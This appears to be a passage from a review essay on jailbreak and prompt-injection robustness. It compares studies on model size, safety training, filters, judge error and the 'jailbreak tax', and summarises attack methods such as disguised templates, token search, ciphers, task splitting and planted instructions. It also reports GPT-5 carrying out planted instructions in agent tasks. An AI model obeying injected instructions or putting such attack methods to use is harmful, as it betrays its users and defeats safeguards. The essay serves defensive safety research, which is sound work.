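Panfilov and colleagues' attackers could adapt their prompts to the target. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, kept the prompts the same and varied the target. Twelve models, from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, received 400 harmful requests in plain form and then the same requests inside published jailbreak prompts. A judge model scored the responses. The disguised requests succeeded much less often with the larger members of both families tested:

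| Target | Plain ASR | Disguised ASR | Odds multiplied by | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18.1 | 2.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 10.9 | 2.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 7.9 | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 10.0 | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 9.8 | 2.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 6.0 | 1.79 |

The disguise raised the success rate by 59 percentage points on the smallest Qwen model (0.5B) and by 11 on the largest (72B). These increases are hard to compare because the large model started from a much lower rate, so odds give a fairer comparison. For the 0.5B model, the odds of success rose from 0.118/0.882, or 0.134, with a plain request to 0.708/0.292, or 2.42, with the disguise. That is an increase by a factor of 18.1, whose logarithm is the 2.90 in the table. For the 72B model, the odds rose about eightfold,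 from 0.018 to 0.144, a shift of 2.06 in log odds.

Disguise therefore multiplied the odds of a harmful answer many times over at every size, but the odds on plain requests fell more with size than this multiplier did. The two models' log-odds differ by 2.82 on disguised requests, and 1.99 of that gap, or about 70%, was already present on plain ones. If the 72B model's odds had risen the full eighteenfold, its disguised ASR would still have been only about 25%.

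If capability protected models by helping them see through disguises, the shift should shrink as models grow. It does shrink in the table, but Pal finds that a small judging error could explain most of the difference between small and large models. The 72B model's plain ASR reflects only about seven successes in 400, so a few refusals wrongly marked as harmful would make its starting level too high and its shift too small. Across all twelve models, the average shift was 2.33 for the six smaller and 2.00 for the six larger. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers and missed 10% of harmful ones, the corrected averages would be 2.59 and 2.56. Those error rates are assumed, but they are not unreasonably high. The larger models in this study clearly refused more often, but there is little sign that they were better at recognizing a disguise.

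Even the differences in refusal may not be due to size. Models under 8 billion parameters ran locally in a compressed 4-bit form, while the larger ones ran on commercial services, possibly with extra filters. The services also had their own settings for how randomly a model chooses words. Some of the larger models were also newer. Pal did not run any model both locally and on a service, which would have shown how much the difference in setup mattered.

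The comparison between Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 7B is cleaner because both ran locally in 4-bit form with the same settings. Disguised ASR still fell, from 70.8% for the 0.5B model to 51.2% for the 7B model. However, 31% of the 0.5B model's responses to disguised requests were neither clear refusals nor clear answers, compared with 12% for the 7B model, and the judge may have counted some of this confused text as harmful. As a stress test, Pal subtracted the unclear share from each model's ASR, which left the 0.5B and 7B models almost level at 39.7% and 38.9%, and the 72B model at 11.2%. The subtraction is deliberately harsh, but the only gap that remains is between 7B and 72B, and the difference in how those two models ran could explain it.

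Two of the other models were far from the trend. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a disguised ASR of 25.4%, less than half that of the slightly smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Mixtral 8x7B, with 47 billion parameters, had a disguised ASR of 41.0%. Mixtral uses only about 13 billion of its parameters for each token and is the oldest model in the study, so either its effective size or its training could explain its result.

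### How general the trend is

Other recent studies mostly find that larger models are harder to jailbreak, with many exceptions. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that attacks raised the share of harmful responses by about 21 percentage points in the three models with up to 31 billion parameters. The average increase over all eight models was 7.6 points, which implies almost none for the five larger ones.

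Three of those five even gave fewer harmful responses under attack than without it. A model that does better under attack is probably reacting to the attack itself, so this result may not show that larger models are unaffected by disguise, as the protective view holds. Maple and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained models to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless prompts, as Claude v1.3 did with role play. Other possible causes they mention are judging errors and models' failure to understand the altered prompts. They consider the comparison by size tentative because it covers so few models.

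*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.64 between model size and attack success rate (ASR), but with only seven models, the correlation was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). Models of similar size also differed widely, with an ASR of 62.0% for Mistral 7B and 18.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. In *JailBound* (2026), the 14B version of Qwen 2.5, the 9B version of Qwen 3.5 and the 12B version of Gemma all had higher ASRs than the smaller and larger versions tested in their families.

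A peak in the middle would make sense if both views were partly right, with the smallest models unable to follow a disguised prompt and the largest able to recognize the disguise. But differences in safety training between versions could produce the same pattern.

The type of attack may matter too. Pal notes that Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within families from 7B to 70B. Their attacks included prompts optimized against the target, whereas Pal used fixed prompts, and few of their models were as small as Pal's smallest. A model can resist a well-known prompt because its developers trained it on similar ones, so fixed prompts probably make newer and larger models look more robust than they are. Capability may also make an attack harder without preventing it. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), which used an automated search, found that larger models generally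 took more rounds to jailbreak, though size did not fully predict the number.

Comparisons among the strongest models give the view less support. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used two of Panfilov and colleagues' four methods on three recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers in 5.8% of attempts, Fable 5 in 2.7% and Fable 5.1 in 8.2%. All three rates are low, but the newest model, Fable 5.1, was the easiest to jailbreak. If capability were the main protection, one would expect later models to be at least as robust as earlier ones.

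### When attackers improve too

A further objection is that attackers also gain from progress. A deployed model keeps the same capabilities until its developer updates it, while the models available to attack it get better. A model that starts out safer than its predecessors can therefore become easier to jailbreak without changing. For example, the predicted ASR for Qwen 2.5 72B in that table rises from 27% to 94% as the attacker improves, although its own capabilities stay the same.

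Improving the target also doesn't help much if attackers improve at the same rate. When attacker and target are equally capable, the fitted curves predict an ASR of 79% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 94% for the 72B version, and 39% for Llama 3.1 8B and 82% for the 70B version. Part of the increase may be due to the attackers, since very weak models sometimes fail to write a usable attack prompt. But these results show no sign that larger models are safer against equally capable attackers. A target is safer when it is more capable than its attacker, and it loses that advantage once a comparable model is available without safety training.

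The view that capability protects is more plausible when the attacker's ability is fixed, as it may be for people without AI help. Panfilov and colleagues assume a human score of 0.898 on MMLU-Pro and forecast that manual red-teaming will become less effective as models pass that level. The curve implies this decline, but the predicted success rates are doubtful. Their forecast uses a value of $b$ that gives an evenly matched attacker a success rate of about 31%, while the median value in their table of individual fits, excluding the same outliers, gives about 77%.

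Panfilov and colleagues also acknowledge that people learn in ways the four methods don't capture. Someone who discovers a weakness can exploit it with other requests, and a new method can succeed at a capability gap where older ones failed. Some researchers train models specifically to attack other models. This training could make a model a much better attacker than its general ability suggests, although such models often do poorly against targets they were not trained on. Because a model's robustness depends on who is attacking it, Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out.

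## The view that safety training matters more than capability

The third view is that developers' decisions about safety training explain more of the difference between models than general ability does. These decisions include how much safety training to give a model, which harms to cover and how many harmless requests the model may wrongly refuse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 leading AI systems, similarly concludes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on the effort its developer puts into building, testing and deploying them.

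Equally capable models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks, but it is hard to show that safety training causes the difference, because developers rarely disclose how much of it they do. Many studies therefore attribute to safety training any difference that capability doesn't explain, although models also differ in their pretraining data, their filters and the software around them.

The four early Llama models that Panfilov and colleagues left out of their curve are a good example. Three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8B version of Llama 3 resisted jailbreaking even by attackers far more capable than themselves. Panfilov and colleagues note that Llama 2 was known for refusing even some harmless requests, and that Meta seems to have trained Llama 3 8B on adversarial prompts. Later Llama models were easier to jailbreak and followed the same trend as other developers' models. Llama 3.1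 8B is the same size as Llama 3 8B, so a change in training is the more likely explanation.

### Same size, different training

A more direct test keeps a model's size fixed and changes its training. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked four versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The first version had only been pretrained. Later stages added training on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally on rewards for answers that a program could check. For comparison, they also attacked three sizes of Qwen 2.5, as well as Qwen 3 4B with and without extra safety training.

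They used 200 HarmBench requests and three kinds of attack: an automated search for token strings, a model that rewrites the request after each failure, and ready-made templates. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after ten steps.

| Target model | Token search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, pretraining only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
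| Tulu 3 8B, after preferences | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after checkable rewards | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen 3 4B, extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Training made a large difference among models of the same size. The pretrained Tulu model answered every request, while the next version resisted at least half of them under every attack. The two later training stages undid much of that protection. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few adversarial prompts and that the checkable rewards did little to reinforce refusals. If so, training for other purposes weakened the refusals, much as the idea of competing objectives would predict.

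Model size mattered more when measured in log-odds than it appears to in percentages. The success rate of templates rose from 50% to 90% between the second and fourth versions of Tulu, a shift of 2.2 in log-odds. It fell only from 99% to 94% between the smallest and largest Qwen 2.5 models, but that is still a shift of about 1.8. For token search, the shift was 3.6 with size and 1.0 between the same two Tulu versions.

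Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed on half of the requests. That amount rose twentyfold from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to 7B for token search, but only 2.8-fold for templates. They conclude that size protects well against attacks that need a lot of computation and poorly against those that need little. Much of the twentyfold rise comes from running a model about fifteen times larger, since each step of the token search runs the target more than a hundred times. Disguised prompts usually need little computation, and size did little against attacks of that kind.

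Extra safety training had mixed effects on Qwen 3 4B. It cut the success rate of rewriting attacks from 98% to 75%, barely changed the rate for templates, and raised the rate for token search from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the training used adversarial prompts in natural language, which the strings found by token search don't resemble. That would explain why the training didn't help, but not why it made the model more vulnerable. Protection also varied by topic. With templates, an attacker needed about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime, probably because safety datasets cover some harms much more thoroughly than others.

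Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied how model size affects robustness without any safety training in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained models to sort texts into two classes, then added strings of tokens to the texts to make the models sort them wrongly. Across Pythia, a family of open research models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded against the smallest model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million, and on a task about word lengths, size made no difference.

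Howe and colleagues then trained the models against the attack. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of pool examples and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. They also kept most of their protection when the added string appeared slightly earlier in the text than in training. No model was reliably protected when the string came at the start of the text.

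These were sorting tasks with mostly meaningless strings, so the figures are weak evidence about disguised requests. But the pattern matches what Ganguli and colleagues saw in 2022, when larger models were harder to attack only if they had been trained to be harmless. Howe and colleagues also gave harmful requests to Qwen 2.5 chat models, which have had safety training, and resistance rose steadily with size. Size may therefore help mainly by making safety training more effective, in which case the second and third views are partly compatible.

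### Two public competitions

Outsiders can compare the leading commercial models, though they can't retrain them. The company Gray Swan AI has run two large competitions with AISI and several developers, in which members of the public attacked models for prizes. Both competitions mainly tested prompt injection against agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first competition, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Each deployment gave the agent a role, some tools and a set of rules, and gave the attacker a goal, such as leaking private data, producing prohibited content or taking a forbidden action. Attackers didn't know which model they were attacking. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers got every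 model to break its rules in every deployment it faced.

Attackers could write to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and planted instructions succeeded in 27.1%. Direct requests for prohibited content, the closest equivalent to a jailbreak, succeeded in 4.8%.

The organizers then replayed 4,700 of the attacks against 19 models. They found only a weak positive correlation between the models' robustness and their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. According to AISI's report, capability explains about 10% of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097), but the report uses data from the same competition, so it is not independent confirmation. Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, had similar abilities but differed greatly in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than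 GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second competition, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker could plant instructions in one piece of material, such as an email or a code file, and had to make the agent do something harmful while hiding it from the user. About 8,600 of 272,000 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the more capable models.

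The correlation between attack success rate and score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA test, was −0.31 and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.3). Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability, but 13 models are too few to support that conclusion. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with capability being strongly protective or mildly harmful. The comparison also mixed three models that reasoned before acting, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten that did not.

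The competition did find a fairly consistent order of robustness. When the organizers replayed successful attacks on other models, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a deeper weakness in how all these models follow instructions.

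Training aimed at a threat doesn't guarantee robustness to it. Meta built SecAlign 70B specifically to resist prompt injection, yet it was among the less robust models in the competition. Results for the same model without that training would show how much the training helped.

### A benchmark with a similar result

In October 2026, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that plants instructions in files, program output and other material that an agent encounters during long computing tasks. It combines 40 tasks with 56 attacks. Across 19 models, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. The correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, the test that Panfilov and colleagues used, was −0.28. This correlation covers only 16 of the models and omits GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, so it is about as uncertain as the correlation from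 the competition.

The lowest figure, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending limit cut its runs short. An automatic check for traces of a successful attack put its rate at 11.4%.

Changing the models' instructions produced a more telling result. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues chose tasks and attacks to which five of the models were especially vulnerable, and added an explicit warning about planted instructions. The attacks' average success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The warning can't have made the models more capable, so they must already have been able to ignore many of the attacks. This supports the idea that developers' choices matter, although writing a warning isn't safety training. Some models also completed fewer of their tasks with the warning, including Gemma 3 12B, whose completion rate fell by 17 percentage points.

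All of this evidence is only indirectly relevant to jailbreaks, and a developer that handles one threat well might handle the other badly. The poetry experiment by Bisconti and colleagues is more relevant because it disguised harmful requests. Its success rates also varied far more between developers than between model sizes.

### Differences within model families

Someone who believes that capability protects can reply that a weak correlation across developers may hide a strong one within each developer's models. Suppose that the log-odds of a successful attack on model $i$ from developer $d$ are

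$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_i}{1-\mathrm{ASR}_i}=\alpha_d-\beta c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the model's capability and $\alpha_d$ reflects everything its developer does that affects robustness. If $\alpha_d$ varies a great deal, a chart of all the models will show little relation between capability and robustness, even if $\beta$ is large and every developer's stronger models are safer than its weaker ones.

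The second competition offers some support for this. Attacks succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.3% of attempts, on the more capable Sonnet 4.5 in 1.0%, and on Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three, in 0.5%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was likewise more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. Dziemian and colleagues illustrate the importance of training with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, which both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond but had attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. Those rates differ by a factor of about 1.8, whereas the rates for Haiku and Opus differ by a factor of 2.6.

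The effect of model size varies by family. In INFUSE, the larger Llama and Gemma models were more robust than the smaller ones, but Qwen 2.5 32B was more vulnerable than the 14B version (25.7% compared with 20.9%). Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5, 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano, and 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of its task and carried them out alongside the user's request. Jailbreak results within families are similarly mixed, as the Qwen and Llama comparisons by Panfilov and colleagues showed.

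The reply is therefore right that a weak overall correlation can't rule out a protective effect of capability within a model family, but the evidence for that effect is inconsistent. Even a regular pattern like Claude's would not prove that capability is the cause, because a developer may give its best model the most safety training. For now, a model's developer seems to be a better guide to its robustness than its score on a test of general ability.

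### Refusals and filters

A developer can strengthen the filters around a model without changing what the model itself would refuse, so a test of the whole system doesn't measure safety training alone.

AISI's experts look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of harmful requests, and they have found at least one in every system they have tested. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological weapons and other biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The second took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new method.

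Developers were improving their safety training over this period, but they also added real-time monitoring and began to fix known jailbreaks faster. AISI's comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes. Expert time also doesn't measure the number of attempts, which can be very large. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a system that had refused.

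Differences between systems of the same period are better evidence that developers' effort matters. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, AISI's Xander Davies says that the latest models from some companies take his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others take about five hours. Protection also varies within a single system, which would not happen if it came from a general ability to see through disguises. AISI found jailbreaks much more easily for requests outside biological misuse, partly because some filters screen for only one kind of harm.

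In later tests, developing a jailbreak still took hours. The Decoder reported that in 2026, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

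Anthropic's recent models show that a model's refusals and the filters around it can differ in what they stop. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with what it calls safety classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses in cybersecurity. Soon afterward, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company denied that this was a real jailbreak and stressed the strength of its classifiers. Such disputes are likely when one side tests whether the model will answer and the other considers what the whole system prevents.

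In its system card for two later models, Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This does not rule out less serious jailbreaks. Anthropic's proposed draft severity scale for hacking-related jailbreaks has five levels, based on factors that include how much an attacker gains and across how many tasks. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that added safety instructions improved its behaviour in Anthropic's own chat application.

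Newer Claude models have not been consistently more robust to prompt injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking it.

Filters can block harmless prompts. SecurityBrief UK notes that Fable 5's classifiers block some because they have a wider safety margin than those of earlier models. Like Wei and colleagues, AISI warns that filters need to improve along with the model they protect. Anyone running an open-weight model can switch off its filters and cheaply remove its trained refusals, so AISI has seen less progress in protecting these models, however capable they are.

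## Whether low attack success shows refusal or inability

An attack can fail because the model refuses or because it is unable to do what the attacker wants. The attack success rate (ASR) counts both as failures, so a low rate may reflect good safety training in one model and inability in another. This complicates comparisons between weak and strong models.

### Three conditions for success

A disguised prompt succeeds only if the model understands the hidden request, does not refuse it, and answers well enough for the response to be harmful. The chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

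$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{understands})\times P(\text{no refusal}\mid\text{understands})\times P(\text{harmful answer}\mid\text{understands, no refusal}).$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability covers only the prompts that have met the earlier conditions, so multiplying them is valid even though the abilities are related. The table applies the formula to three invented models.

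| Invented model | Understands | Does not refuse | Answers well enough | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Middling | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 36% |
| Strong and well trained | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 9.5% |

The ASR rises and then falls as models become more capable, so the trend a researcher finds depends on which models they test. A researcher who tested only the weak and middling models would find that attacks succeed more often on more capable models. AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection against agents, reported this pattern, called inverse scaling. Testing only the middling and strong models would instead lead the researcher to conclude that capability protects against the attack.

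The weak and strong models have similar ASRs for different reasons. The weak model misunderstands 60% of the prompts, refuses 16%, and answers another 12% too poorly to be useful. The strong model refuses 90% and hardly ever fails in any other way. If the weak model understood every prompt but otherwise behaved the same, its ASR would rise to 30%.

The drop in ASR for the strong model depends on the assumption that it refuses more often than the middling one. Greater capability presumably improves both understanding and answer quality, which raises the ASR. If the strong model refused only as often as the middling one, its ASR would be 47.5%, the highest of the three. The disagreement about capability is therefore mostly about whether refusal improves fast enough to offset these other gains.

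### What replaces the refusals

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) measured understanding separately from refusal in ten open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models received 200 harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and English, and the same requests rewritten in a different set of characters. Rewriting the Arabic requests lowered the average refusal rate from 93% to 25%. A judge that counted every non-refusal as a success would have reported an attack success rate of about 75%.

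Most of those responses were useless to an attacker. About 64% of the responses to the rewritten Arabic requests were off topic. No model gave specific, usable harmful content for more than 4.5% of the requests in any rewritten form. Bin Safi cut responses off at 96 tokens, which might have hidden some harmful content, but a smaller test with a 256-token limit gave similar results.

Bin Safi tested whether the attacks failed because the models couldn't read the rewritten requests. Each model saw a rewritten request with four similar candidate meanings, and Bin Safi recorded the probability it gave to each answer letter. The model wrote no response, so it could not refuse. Bin Safi excluded results where a model could not handle this format even when one option was an exact copy of the request. In all twelve remaining combinations of model and script, the model identified the meaning more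 often than it answered or refused the request, by 22 to 80.5 percentage points. Qwen3 4B chose the right meaning for 78.5% of the rewritten Arabic requests but refused only about 5% of them.

Evidently, a model can respond to a request without working out what it means, even when it is able to. When Bin Safi had five models decode the request first and then answer their own decoding, refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations. Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate on the rewritten Hindi requests rose from 34% to 86%. Decoding first restored refusals in many cases, as the protective view would predict. But the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, had both the highest refusal rate on rewritten Arabic requests (74%) and the highest rate of usable harmful answers to them (4%). Refusals and harmful answers could both rise as a model understands more of what it receives.

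Translation has opposite effects on weak and strong models. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help with it, and examined the answers when the model had fetched the page. In four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% for English requests to 52.7% for requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. In four commercial models, it rose from 46.5% to 60.7%.

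The smaller models' estimated refusal rate stayed near 25%, while the share of responses that failed to provide a usable answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. In a separate test, these models could state the aim of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the other four languages. When Nawal and colleagues left out copyright requests, translation had little effect on the harm rate where the smaller models understood the request (67.9% in English and 71.0% in translation), but the rate fell from 63.8% to 53.7% where they did not.

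Oddly, these models gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests they had apparently not understood. The web page may explain this, since a model can pass on harmful material without understanding what the user wants it for. In such cases, the three-part formula overstates the importance of understanding. The study also measured understanding and harm in separate responses and relied on automated judges, so its explanation is plausible but not proven.

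Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave AI agents harmful tasks, both whole and split into steps meant to look harmless on their own. The leading commercial agents often refused the whole tasks but seldom refused the steps. The steps were also simpler and so easier to complete. A high success rate on split tasks therefore reflects easier work as well as fewer refusals.

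### The jailbreak tax

Disguising a harmful request can get past a model's refusal but make its answer worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss of quality in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Harmful instructions are hard to grade for accuracy, so the researchers trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then jailbroke those models. Across eight jailbreaks and five benchmarks, accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

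Researchers at Anthropic then examined how the loss changes with capability. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless science questions from five benchmarks, most of them in biology, and put the results to five Claude models. If $A_0$ is a model's accuracy on the plain questions and $A_J$ its accuracy under a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is

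$$\frac{A_0-A_J}{A_0}.$$

It averaged 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort. At that setting, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 was still more accurate on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 was without a jailbreak.

Part of the difference arises because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and the stronger models could decode some that Haiku could not. Across all the models, accuracy loss averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning, and 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recall. Jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce accuracy more (rank correlation 0.69). A long disguise may therefore make an answer less useful even when the model doesn't refuse.

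These results suggest that a successful jailbreak of a stronger model will tend to do more harm. They do not show that jailbreaks are more likely to succeed on stronger models, because the questions were harmless and gave the models little reason to refuse. Zhu and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy separately from whether a jailbreak worked. Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current filters.

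Haiku kept 66.9% of its accuracy and Opus kept 92.3%. If we roughly treat these figures as each model's combined chance of understanding a request and answering it well, Opus's ASR would be 1.38 times Haiku's when both refused equally often. The two ASRs would be equal if Opus's chance of not refusing were just over a quarter lower than Haiku's. Models often differ in refusal by more than that, so refusals could outweigh the difference in ability.

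An attack can get past safeguards without making the answers much less useful. An automated search optimized one attack against Anthropic's filters, and it got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts past them. The attack reduced accuracy by less than 5% on the three models the filters protect.

The study covers only one family of models, and its comparison between Haiku and Opus doesn't separate the effect of capability from that of thinking effort. The low jailbreak tax on Opus may not hold for longer tasks. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training fell by an average of 40% under a subset of the jailbreaks.

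### How the judge changes the result

Different judges can produce very different success rates for the same attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 requests for each model. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% (144 of 150) with a judge that only checked for common refusal phrases, but 2.7% (4 of 150) with a stricter judge, a model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The attack ranked first of the eight with the refusal-phrase judge and last with the stricter one.

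The researchers read 50 responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The model had apparently treated the prompt as a translation exercise, and the keyword judge had counted these responses as jailbreaks.

No judge was consistently the most lenient or the most severe. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7% but found no successes for an attack that used fictional scenarios, which scored 37.3% with the stricter judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues did not validate the judges against independent labels, so their results show that the judges disagreed but not which was right in each case.

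The ranking of attacks also depended on how the researchers allocated attempts. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request initially succeeded 64% of the time, and the fictional scenarios 32%. When the researchers cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one and allowed the fictional scenarios five responses per request instead of one, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the fictional scenarios' rate rose to 66%. Because the number of responses and the breadth of the search changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

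Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge error. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of harmful responses that the judge correctly identifies, and $f$ the share of safe responses that it wrongly marks as harmful. When each request gets one response, the expected ASR is

$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose that two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and that the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. If it flags as harmful 76% of the first system's harmful responses and 16% of its safe ones, the reported ASR is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second system, the reported ASR is 60%. The reported ASRs differ by 14 points even though the systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

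Judges' error rates vary between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges frequently mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. Pal, who tested models of very different sizes, found that judges agreed less with people where ASR was high. This variation is a particular problem when comparing models of different capability, because weak models produce more of the confused answers that are hard to classify.

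### Pairing plain and disguised requests

The MLCommons benchmark gives each model the same requests in plain and disguised form, so it can separate the effect of an attack from how readily the model answers in general. Maple and colleagues score the responses to both versions with the same judge and call the difference in the share of safe responses the resilience gap.

They chose the requests so that an attack would have some refusals to overcome. From about 12,000 prompts, they kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two of 12 models, then favored prompts that most of the models handled safely. Two people selected 24 prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm, 264 in all.

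Unsafe response rates changed most for requests that models seldom answered without the attack. Under attack, the rate rose from 1.6% to 16.7% for violent crimes but fell from 20.3% to 17.7% for sexual content. Maple and colleagues note that rates that start high have less room to rise, and that the prompts were not a random sample of each kind of harm.

Pairing shows how much a disguise changed the outcome, but not why. A model that can't read the disguise may have the same small gap as one that reads it and refuses. Role play and templates drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while encodings and other surface changes to a request drew them only 12.0% to 14.9%. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may have failed to decode the encoded prompts, in which case the low rate is weak evidence about their safety training.

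The benchmark's judge is another source of uncertainty. On a set of 859 responses labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the full benchmark. If the judge wrongly flagged safe responses at that rate, the ASR would be about 37.9% even if every response were safe, but the reported average under attack was only 18.7%. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than those in the full benchmark, many of which may be clear refusals. The judge's error rates on the full benchmark are therefore unknown.

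If the judge's error rates were the same for plain and disguised requests, subtracting one ASR from the other would give

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{disguised}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{plain}}=(t-f)(\alpha_{\text{disguised}}-\alpha_{\text{plain}}).$$

If the error rates were the same for disguised and undisguised prompts, the false alarms would cancel, although the measured gap would still be smaller than the true one. But responses to disguised prompts are harder to judge, so the error rates probably differ and the false alarms only partly cancel.

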